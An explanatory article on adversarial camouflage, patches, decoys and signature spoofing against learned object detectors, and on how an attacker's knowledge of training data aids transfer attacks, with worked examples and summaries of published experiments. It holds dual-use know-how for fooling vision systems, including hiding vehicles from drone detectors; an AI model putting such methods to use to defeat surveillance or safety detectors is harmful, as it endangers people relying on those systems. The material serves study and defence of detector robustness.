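# Adversarial camouflage and signature spoofing against learned detectors: what an attacker gains from knowing the training data

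## What a learned detector does and how it can be wrong

A detector takes in an image or other sensor data and outputs which objects are present, where they are and a confidence score for each. Early detectors used rules that engineers wrote by hand, for instance about edges and contours. Most detectors now are learned detectors, which are neural networks that learn their rules from labelled examples. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and software for searching aerial photographs use them.

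People can deliberately fool learned detectors with adversarial camouflage or signature spoofing. Adversarial camouflage covers most of an object's surface with a pattern that a computer has optimised to mislead a detector from many angles. An object's signature is the characteristic image, heat, echo, sound or radio emission that gives it away, and signature spoofing produces a signature that makes a detector report an object that is absent or of another kind. Both techniques exploit features that the detector learned in training, so anyone who knows or can guess the training examples should have an advantage. It is hard to judge how big that advantage is, or how much of it remains outside a laboratory, without knowing what a detector computes and how researchers count its mistakes.

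### One image through a detector

Given a drone photograph, 640 pixels on each side, of a single green truck, the detector turns the pixels into a long list of candidate boxes. For each box, the network outputs four numbers for position and size and a score for every class on its list, such as "truck", "car" or "kite" (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024). Some models add an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. The detector uses these scores to compute one confidence value per box.

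Recent models in the YOLO family, a line of fast detectors in wide commercial use, evaluate about 8,400 candidate positions in an image of this size, according to *TrackFlood* (2026). RT-DETR, which uses the transformer architecture better known from language models, always produces 300 candidates. Older designs such as Faster R-CNN first propose promising regions, then classify and refine them.

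Nearly all the candidate boxes lie on grass or road and score close to zero, so the detector discards them for falling below its confidence threshold. That may still leave a dozen boxes around the truck, each a few pixels off from the next. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent detector in the YOLO family, describes this step as keeping the box with the highest confidence, deleting every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 40 pixels, one of them shifted 10 pixels lengthways, share 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, so their IoU is 0.82. If the limit is 0.5, the detector deletes the lower-confidence box. A second truck parked some way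 off keeps its own box because that box doesn't overlap the first.

Most detectors built on convolutional networks still need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). YOLO26 and the transformer designs skip it because they learn in training to give one box per object.

To hide the truck, an attacker's pattern has to push every candidate box on it below the threshold. If the pattern pushes only the best box below, the detector keeps the next best one instead of discarding it as a duplicate.

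The threshold also makes many striking pictures of adversarial camouflage less convincing, because a pattern can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the object. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in film printed with an adversarial pattern and ran photographs of it through several detectors with the threshold at 0.25. In one example, the confidence for the car fell from 0.90 to 0.74. It would have to fall by another 0.49 to reach the threshold, so the detector still reports the car, and any system that uses the report still brakes, counts or raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.80, the detector would have missed the car, but setting the threshold that high also makes it miss real objects in ordinary use.

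### Training on green trucks

A detector learns to assign scores during training. People draw and label boxes around the trucks in thousands of photographs. The training program runs each photograph through the network, compares the output with the labels, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, often millions of them) to reduce the loss. Nguyen and colleagues divide the usual loss into parts for errors in class, objectness and box placement. For a box that holds an object, the objectness part is −ln(p), where p is the score the network gave. This part is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1.

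Because that sum contains no definition of a truck, the network can use any feature that lowers the loss on the examples. Suppose the examples include 10,000 trucks, of which 9,000 are green and 9,500 are seen from directly above, mostly on dirt roads. The kinds of examples and how often each occurs make up the training distribution. A network trained on these examples may come to rely on green paint, an oblong outline and a brown background, because they nearly always appear with the label in these photographs.

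A photograph of a white truck taken from the roadside is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the examples the detector learned from. The detector may still find the truck, since wheels and windows could be enough, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will. A green shipping container on a dirt road, seen from above, may score very well as a truck because it resembles the training examples. Both mistakes can happen without an attack, but someone who knew the mix of training examples could have guessed at them. This is the simplest advantage that knowing the training data might give an attacker.

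The attacker does not need the actual photographs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on image classifiers, compares the attacker's data with the target builder's by distribution, because any data set is only a sample from one. Someone who flew a drone over similar roads with similar trucks on them would have different pictures drawn from roughly the same distribution.

### Counting the mistakes

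A miss is a real object that the detector fails to report. A false alarm is a reported object that is not there, or is not what the detector says it is. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if it has the correct label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box a person drew. Here is an invented test with five real trucks, A to E, and a threshold of 0.25.

| Box | Confidence | Overlap with a real truck | Result |
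|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 with A | A found |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 with B | B found |
| 3 | 0.71 | none (a green container) | false alarm |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.74 with C | C found |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 with D | false alarm, and D missed |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.70 with E | below the threshold, so E missed |

The detector reports five boxes for five real objects. Three boxes are right, so there are two false alarms and two missed objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The miss rate is the share of real objects that are missed, which is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Box 5 shows that one poorly placed box can cause both a false alarm and a miss.

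AP50, the average precision at 50% overlap, summarizes the whole list in one number without fixing a threshold. To compute it, we go down the boxes from the highest confidence and note the precision each time we find a new truck. The precision is 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B, 3/4 at C and 4/6 at E. D is never found and counts as zero, so the average over the five trucks is 0.68. Truck E contributes to that figure even though the detector never reports it at its working threshold. AP50 depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Camouflage that lowered every truck's score from 0.9 to 0.2 would raise the miss rate at the working threshold to 100%, but it could leave AP50 unchanged if the evaluation kept the low-scoring boxes and the false alarms scored even lower.

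Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. For camouflaged cars, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) defines it as the percentage of vehicles detected in normal paint that the detector no longer finds in camouflage. If all five trucks in the invented test are camouflaged and the only change is that truck C's score drops to 0.20, the miss rate rises from 40% to 60%. The attack success rate is 1 out of 3, or 33%, because it excludes D and E, which the detector had already missed in normal paint.

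Researchers also define success differently. Some studies that Nguyen and colleagues survey count an attack as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses the success rate in its physical test because AP50 is unreliable on so few photographs. It picks the threshold that best balanced precision and misses on ordinary images. *VFACamou* (2026) reports success at several thresholds, which is better practice because an attack success rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

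Sometimes the detector finds the object but gets the label wrong. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) illustrates a test in which a model labeled a car in its original paint as a car with 87% confidence, and the same car under an adversarial texture as a kite with 85% confidence. The wrong box is both a missed car and a false detection of a kite. How much this matters depends on the use. Software that counts vehicles would count one too few, while a system that stops for any solid object in its path might still stop.

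### Patches, camouflage, decoys and signals

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, got spam past simple learned filters by changing a few words. Many accounts date the idea to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks mislabel photographs. Biggio and Roli call that date a misconception. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, credit Alexey Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical demonstration, in 2016. Attacks on face recognition and traffic signs followed within two years, and later attacks used clothing, shaped objects, projected light and lasers.

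Training adjusts a detector's weights step by step to lower the loss on a fixed set of photographs. Most of these attacks use the same kind of calculation, but they keep the weights fixed and change the picture to lower a different quantity, which is small when the detector makes the mistake the attacker wants. *FCA* (2021), an early method for covering a whole car, uses the objectness score, because the detector is closer to missing the car when that score is lower. Attackers can change the pixels after the camera records them (a digital attack) or change the object or the light beforehand (a physical attack). A physical attack has to work at different distances and angles, in different weather, and within the limits of a printer.

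An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of an object or scene. It is cheap, but it stops working when it faces away from the camera or is blocked. Adversarial camouflage extends the pattern over most of the object's surface, which requires a three-dimensional model of the object and views of it from many sides. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which helps an object blend into its background, an adversarial pattern may look garish to a person because it is designed to lower the detector's score. *TACO* (2024) compared an optimised truck texture with a plain colour, a simple military pattern and random pixels, and the optimised texture reduced detection much more than the others on every model tested.

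Decoys and emitted signals can imitate the signature of something that is not there. A decoy is a physical object with the signature of another, such as an inflatable truck. A decoy that resembles the real thing closely enough needs no optimisation and also fools people. An emitted signal goes straight to the sensor. Wei and colleagues describe attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, where false pulses make obstacles appear on an empty road or hide real ones.

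### What the attacker knows

Knowing the detector's weights, its architecture (the design of the network before training), or some or all of its training data could help an attacker with any of this. So could query access, which is the ability to feed the detector inputs of his own choosing and read the outputs. An attacker may have some of these without the others. If a company trains a public design on its own secret photographs, the architecture is known but the weights and data are not. An online image-recognition service may keep all three private and still return an answer for any picture a customer sends.

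Papers tend to describe the four with only two or three terms. "White-box" means full access to the target model, and most definitions include the training data. Some papers use "black-box" to mean the opposite. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reserves it for an attacker who can only send queries, and calls an attacker with similar training data "grey-box". But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) applies "black-box" to a class of attacks in which the attacker has some or all of the training data, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) uses it when the target's structure and parameters are unknown. The same experiment can therefore be called grey-box in one paper and black-box in another.

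In this literature, "black-box" often means only that the attacker doesn't know the target model's weights. In a typical test, the attacker designs a pattern on their own surrogate model and tries it on the target, hoping it will transfer because the two models learned similar features. If both models were trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, the attacker had access to the target's training data even if the paper calls the test black-box. All the detectors that Di and colleagues tried on their Peugeot were trained on COCO. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks by their assumptions and found that in the most studied setting, the attacker cannot query the target but has a surrogate whose training data match the target's distribution.

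Attackers also rarely know nothing about the data. Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the detector is for, and so knows roughly what kind of pictures its builders used. For self-driving cars, *The Attack Generator* (2019) assumes that an attacker has at least pictures of similar traffic, since anyone can film from the roadside. Real attackers probably have plenty of data that only partly match the detector's training data. Suya and colleagues think this case may be the most relevant in practice, but they found very little work on it.

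## Why the training data can tell an attacker how to fool a detector

Training rewards a network for using any feature that tends to go with the label, so two networks trained on similar photographs will probably rely on some of the same features. A change to a truck that spoils those features should lower its score on both. This is the main reason to expect that an attacker who has pictures similar to the training data, but has never seen the detector's weights, can still fool it. A detector with only two features is enough to show this reasoning and how accurate the attacker's knowledge has to be.

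### A detector with two features

Suppose a detector measures how oblong each patch of an image is (x₁) and how green it is (x₂). Trucks average 1 for oblongness and 2 for greenness, and background averages −1 and −2. Individual patches scatter around these averages in a bell curve, with a variance of 1 in each feature. Write x for the pair of measurements and m for the average truck, (1, 2). If trucks and background are equally common, the best score for telling them apart is

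2m·x = 2x₁ + 4x₂

and the detector reports a truck when the score is above 0. The average truck scores 2 + 8 = 10, and the average patch of background scores −10. Because of the scatter, the detector misses about 1% of ordinary trucks.

An attacker now repaints or reshapes the truck so that its measurements move by a total distance of 3. The score falls fastest in the direction −m, which points from the average truck towards the average background. Each unit moved in that direction lowers the score by 4.47, the length of the weight vector (2, 4), so the score falls by 13.4 in total. The average truck now scores −3.4 and the detector misses it, along with about 78% of all trucks altered in the same way.

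To do this, the attacker has to know which direction to push. If the estimated direction is off by an angle θ, the score falls by only 13.4 × cos θ. At 60 degrees the fall is 6.7, which leaves the average truck at 3.3, so the detector still reports it. The average truck's score drops to the detection threshold of zero when 13.4 × cos θ equals 10, which happens at about 42 degrees.

Gaps in the attacker's data can easily cause an error that large. An attacker whose photographs show trucks in every colour would conclude that only the outline matters and change the truck in the direction (−1, 0). That direction is 63 degrees off and lowers the truck's score by only 6 points, so the detector still finds it. An attacker who knew only about the green paint would be 27 degrees off and lower the score by 12 points, enough to evade the detector. A bigger change makes up for worse knowledge. With a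 distance of 5 instead of 3, the attack on the average truck works at any error up to 63 degrees.

Averaging ten other trucks from the same distribution typically gives the direction to within about 8 degrees. But real images have far more than two features. With 10,000 features and the same distance between trucks and background, the attacker would need roughly 2,500 examples to get within 42 degrees. A random push of length 3 would typically move the score by only about 0.13, so guessing the direction would not work.

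Reversing the signs in the same calculation shows how an attacker can cause a false alarm. A change of length 3 along +m raises the score of an average background patch from −10 to 3.4, and the detector reports a truck that isn't there. If the direction is 60 degrees off, the score rises only to −3.3 and the detector reports nothing.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a general account of why this happens. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

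E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. In words, the feature tends to be positive for trucks and negative for background. A feature is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where "inf" means that an attacker has picked the worst change δ from a permitted set. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature, because the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

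Scaled this way, oblongness has a usefulness of 0.71 and greenness 0.89. If the attacker can change the measurements by up to 1.5, these fall to −0.35 and 0.22, so oblongness is non-robust and greenness is robust. If the attacker can change them by up to 3, both are non-robust. Robustness therefore depends on both the feature and how much the attacker can change the image.

A feature can separate the classes reliably even if a small change to it fools the detector. A faint texture that averages 0.1 for trucks and −0.1 for background, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would separate them exactly as well as greenness, since both features' averages lie two standard deviations from zero. If the texture replaces greenness, the best detector gives it a weight of 80, and the average truck still scores 10. But a change of 0.125 in the texture now brings that score to zero, where the attacker previously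 needed a change of at least 2.24. Ordinary training doesn't avoid such features because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, the loss doesn't distinguish them from robust ones.

Features this faint may be of little use to someone painting a truck, because printing, dust and distance would probably blur them away. But the painter doesn't have to keep the change invisible and can directly alter large, robust features such as colour.

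### Photographs rebuilt and relabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain non-robust features by altering the training photographs while keeping the training method the same. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and planes. Their models were image classifiers, which give each picture one label and don't draw boxes around objects.

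In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training photographs. They started with a model trained adversarially, meaning that the program altered each picture in the most damaging permitted way before the model learned from it. Such a model should rely mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the model's last internal layer responded to both in much the same way. The rebuilt picture kept the original's label. Since the random starting picture was unrelated to that label, in principle only the features that the robust model used could still predict it.

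They then trained new classifiers in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures and tested them on untouched photographs. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker may change the pixels by a total length of up to 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on untouched photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
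| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, photographs rebuilt with the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training, photographs rebuilt with an ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training photographs raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Rebuilding the photographs with an ordinary model gave no such protection, so rebuilding alone doesn't explain the gain. A good part of the weakness must therefore come from what the photographs contain. The protection was partial, and accuracy fell to 21.9% when the limit on the attacker's changes doubled to 0.5.

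The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made the robust ones useless. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary model assigned the picture to that class, and then labelled it with that class. The changes had a length of at most 0.5, which is about 2 steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255 when spread evenly over the picture. A person looking through the data set would see normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "frog".

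A new classifier trained only on these pictures still did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels in its training data were random and 43.7% when the wrong label was always the next class on the list, compared with 10% for guessing. On larger ImageNet photographs in nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The faint change to its pixels is almost the only thing that connects a dog labelled "frog" to real frogs, so that change must contain something that real frogs also have.

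The figure for random classes is weaker evidence than the 43.7% for the fixed rule, because robust features may account for some of it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of these features. A simple linear classifier limited to ten robust features, trained on the randomly labelled set, classified 23.5% of the untouched photographs correctly. Trained on the set with the fixed rule, it got 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

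Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), proposed that the new classifier was only copying the old one, which is known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result also holds when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be copying weights. It copies the features, as they had claimed. In their example, a model has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels green pictures "frog". A second model trained on those labels learns the same shortcut and correctly identifies some real frogs. Whether this counts as copying hardly matters to an attacker, because both models now depend on green backgrounds.

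### How a pattern transfers between models

If non-robust features belong to the data distribution, models trained on separate samples from it should learn many of the same ones, and an adversarial example that flips those features should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer by training each of five architectures on the mislabelled pictures they had made with ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often, after normal training, by adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. The theory predicts this result, but five architectures are a small sample, and some other property could make an architecture both good at learning faint patterns and easy to fool.

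Not every adversarial example depends on features of the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built some that exploit only the quirks of one network. He trained a target classifier and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. He then altered each picture in steps that pushed the target's prediction towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten classifiers correct. Finally, he tested the pictures on a newly trained network that he had not used to make them.

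| Limit on the change, and method | Success on the target | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour value by at most 8 steps of 255, standard method | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Same limit, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total length of at most 2.5, standard method | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Same limit, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran's examples almost always fool the target network but almost never fool the new one. Other networks trained on them also learn nothing about the real classes. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new classifier got under 3% of the untouched photographs right, compared with 24% to 33% for classifiers trained on pictures made by the standard method.

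He also showed that a network can be fragile even when its training data allow a robust classifier. He trained one on 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can tell black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But fitting the wrong labels made the network so fragile that a shift of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

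In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also come from such flaws, and say they never meant to blame the data alone. They argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens their account of transfer, since the examples without useful features are the ones that fail to transfer. That seems right, and it limits what an attacker can get from the data. Knowing the data helps an attacker find the weaknesses that models share, but finding the quirks of one network requires its weights or the chance to query it. Even the shared weaknesses aren't fully reliable. In Nakkiran's test, the new network had the same design and training data as the target, and the standard attack still failed on it about half the time under the tighter of his two limits.

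Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. He argues that for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the real data, so every data set has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas don't quite capture the intuitive idea. Their case rests more on the relabelling experiment, because a classifier that had learned only features constructed this way would not have recognised real photographs.

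#### The angle between two models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out when transfer should succeed. Their argument uses the gradient of a model's loss, the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest. In the two-feature detector, the direction that lowers a truck's score fastest is the same for every truck. In a neural network it varies from picture to picture, but for a small change the loss is roughly linear. If the attacker moves a picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

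ε × G × cos θ

where G is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The truck example used the same formula for the fall in score, with ε = 3, G = 4.47 and a product of 13.4 before the angle comes in.

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect how well an attack built on a surrogate model works against the target: the size of the target's gradient, how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. The loss of a complicated surrogate varies more, so the attack calculation may settle on a weak spot that the target doesn't have. Simpler surrogates therefore often work better. The researchers confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, but they did not test object detectors.

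An attacker who knows the training data can reduce θ by training a surrogate on similar pictures. This doesn't change G, which depends on how the builder trained the target. An attacker who knows the data perfectly could therefore fail against a detector with small gradients, while rough knowledge could be enough to fool one with large gradients.

#### Whiskers and noses

The features that models share may be less strange than they seem. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to chance patterns in the data set that have nothing to do with cats or dogs.

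To test this, they trained a classifier on mislabelled pictures, so that it would learn only non-robust features, and tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should have done no better than guessing. To rule out the leakage Goh had found, they assigned the wrong labels by the fixed rule, so that any robust features the classifier learned would lower its accuracy. On the nine ImageNet classes it got 22% to 24% right, where guessing gives 11%. On CIFAR-10 it got only 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing, so the evidence there is weak.

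Springer and colleagues' result on transfer matters more to an attacker. They made adversarial examples on surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training and tested them on ordinary models of other designs. A surrogate with slight adversarial training worked better than an ordinary one. The gain was small when any wrong answer counted as a success, and it shrank with heavier adversarial training. It was large when the target had to give one particular wrong label, which attacks from the ordinary surrogate rarely achieved. This suggests that different models share somewhat larger patterns more than the faintest ones. That would help an attacker who has to work in paint, although all these tests used digital images.

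### Three ways to use knowledge of the data

An attacker can use knowledge of the training data to train a surrogate model, to choose an appearance that the data lack, or to imitate the detector's target class. These methods require different knowledge and should lead to different results, but it is often unclear from a successful attack which one made it succeed.

#### Training a surrogate

To get a surrogate, the attacker needs labelled pictures from roughly the right distribution, or a model someone else has trained on such pictures. The attacker doesn't have to know which features matter, because the surrogate's gradient shows how to change the pattern. If attacks work this way, a computed pattern should do better than plain paint or random colours, and it should also work on other architectures. It should become less effective as the attacker's data differ more from the detector's, because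 the angle between the two models' gradients grows. Only a few experiments, covered in the next section, have measured this decline.

#### Choosing an appearance that the data lack

An attacker who knows what is missing from the training photographs doesn't need a model. If the photographs contain no trucks under snow or with pink stripes, adding either might be enough to make the detector miss a truck. The striped trucks seen in Ukraine, discussed later with the battlefield reports, may be an attempt at this. The knowledge is hard to get, because a sample of a few hundred pictures gives a good idea of what is common in a data set but can't establish that something never occurs in it. The attacker can predict that the detector will miss the truck but can't control what it reports instead, and the effect should fade once the builder adds similar pictures to the training set.

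But an object can look unlike the training data and still be detected. In the two-feature detector, moving the average truck 30 units in either direction along (2, −1), at right angles to m, makes its greenness extremely high or low. Nothing in the training data resembles the result, yet its score is still exactly 10. An unfamiliar appearance helps only if it changes the features that the detector uses, and because a real network isn't linear, the effect is hard to predict without trying it. This is consistent with *TACO*, where random pixels worked poorly even though they are presumably rare on trucks in any training set.

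Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the best case for moving a picture out of the training distribution in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of a surrogate model, which leads across the boundary between the surrogate's classes. Zhu and colleagues retrained the surrogate so that its gradient also approximated the direction in which pictures of a class become more common in the data. Moving a picture in the opposite direction takes it out of its class's distribution, where a model trained on those data should have trouble recognising it.

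With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhu and colleagues' examples fooled VGG19, another classifier, 98.3% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the standard method. Against a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, the rate rose from 3.8% to 58.5%. The surrogates and the standard targets were all trained on ImageNet, and Zhu and colleagues did the retraining on ImageNet's training photographs. Both methods therefore started from surrogates trained on the same data as the targets, and the gain came largely from making better use of those surrogates. The comparison doesn't show how well an attacker with different photographs would do.

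#### Imitating the target class

To cause a false alarm, the attacker gives an object or a patch of background the features of the target class, so the detector should report that class rather than make just any error. A complete replica needs no knowledge of the training data, because a detector that missed it would miss the real thing too. Knowing the data helps with cheap, partial imitations, such as the green container on a dirt road, which work only against detectors that learned to rely on those cues. Zhu and colleagues also ran their method towards a chosen class instead of away from the original one, and in one of their pictures a tree frog visibly takes on the look of corn.

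The cue can lie outside the object. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model makes a chosen mistake whenever the trigger is in view. They turned two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, into networks of objects, linking two objects more strongly the more pictures they appeared in together. They took the best-connected objects as candidate triggers. One was jeans, which appear in Open Images alongside skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. They then relabelled existing pictures that contained the trigger, so they didn't have to stage any photographs, and trained classifiers on the result. The classifiers learned to give the wrong label when the trigger appeared.

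The experiment confirms that a model will use a neighbouring object as a cue when doing so helps it predict the labels. The false labels created the link between trigger and class, so the experiment doesn't show that jeans mislead a model trained on correct labels. Wenger and colleagues were also looking for objects that appear beside many classes, whereas someone faking a truck would want an object that appears beside trucks and little else. An attacker could use the same counts of which objects appear together to list such objects, but would still have to test them on a model to find out whether a detector relies on any of them.

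## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about the training data

If models pick up the same weaknesses from similar data, an attack should succeed less often as the attacker's data become less like the target's. Researchers can test this by training a surrogate model and a target model on different pictures, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and counting how many adversarial examples made on the surrogate also fool the target.

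### Early tests on handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran an early version of this experiment on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves, then trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same architecture, and B was larger. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would fool one network, then tested the altered image on the other two. They also tested magnified versions of these changes. The last two columns show how often the other network misclassified the digit.

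| Made on | Tested on | Training half | Architecture | Smallest changes | Enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same | different | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same | different | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | different | same | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | different | same | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | different | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | different | different | 8.2% | 50% |

Enlarged changes nearly always transferred between networks trained on the same half of the data. Between networks trained on different halves, they worked 22% to 50% of the time, so an attacker with different pictures lost about half of the success or more. Random noise of the same size fooled the networks less than 3% of the time. The effect of the data is less clear for the smallest changes, because examples made on one of the networks did hardly better against a network trained on the same half than against one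 trained on the other half.

The two halves were also so similar that a network trained on one misread about 2.4% of the images in the other. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), networks behave much like linear classifiers, which learn roughly the same weights from different subsets of the same data. Some transfer between the halves is therefore unsurprising.

An attacker with very few pictures can compensate by querying the target, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them on MNIST and that returned only a label for each picture. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a substitute, a surrogate model trained on the target's labels. They then shifted each picture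 in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the service label the shifted pictures, and trained the substitute again on the larger set. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds.

The substitute classified only 67% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, yet the service misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples built on it. Starting from 150 genuine MNIST images instead raised the substitute's accuracy to 81%, but raised the attack's success rate only to 84%. The result was similar for traffic signs. A sign classifier misclassified 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples built on substitutes that started from 500 or 1,000 photographs, and the substitute that started from 500 did about as well as the others or better.

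These success rates depend on large changes to the image. In the digit attack, each pixel's value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a similar classifier that the researchers trained themselves, success fell from 85% to 22% when they cut the limit from 0.5 to 0.25. The attacker also needs a few realistic pictures to start from, because substitute models trained on random noise failed. The attacker must then get thousands of labels from the target. Someone who owns a copy of a commercial detector could probably do that, but someone trying to hide a truck from a passing drone could not.

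### Pictures from Bing and Google

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied attackers who have to guess how the target's builder trained it. They had run into this problem when they tried to test large technology companies' commercial models and didn't know what data to train a surrogate on. DUMB, their attacker model, stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, meaning the share of each class in the training data. The earlier FAIL model by Octavian Suciu and colleagues, as Alecci and colleagues describe it, sorts attackers by what they know of the target's features, architecture and labelled examples, and by which features they can change.

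The DUMB experiments use three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 per set, half from each class. They made four versions of each training set, with one class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the pictures. The most uneven version for cats and dogs had 875 cats and 3,500 dogs.

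They trained three common architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, on each of the 24 training sets, which gave 72 models, 24 for each of three tasks. Each model served as the surrogate for seven computed attacks on all 24 models for its task, for a total of 12,096 tests with 300 altered pictures each. Another 864 tests used six simple distortions that need no surrogate, such as blur, inverted colours or a black square over part of the picture.

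The attacker's data source, model architecture and class balance can each match or differ from the target's, which gives eight cases. All three might match if both sides download the same standard data set and network.

| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance | Success of computed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | same | same | higher |
| 2 | same | same | different | higher |
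| 3 | same | different | same | much lower |
| 4 | same | different | different | much lower |
| 5 | different | same | same | higher |
| 6 | different | same | different | higher |
| 7 | different | different | same | much lower |
| 8 | different | different | different | much lower |

Changing the architecture reduced the attacker's success the most. The computed attacks worked best in the four cases where the attacker's architecture matched the target's and came close to failing in the other four. An attacker with the right architecture and pictures from the wrong search engine (cases 5 and 6) did better than one with the right pictures and the wrong architecture (cases 3 and 4). Alecci and colleagues give most success rates only as charts, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

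Part of this advantage may come from shared training data. The researchers fine-tuned their networks, which usually means starting from public weights already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. If they did so, any two AlexNets in the study had the same starting point and had learned from the same earlier pictures, so a surrogate with the right architecture would also have shared most of the target's training history.

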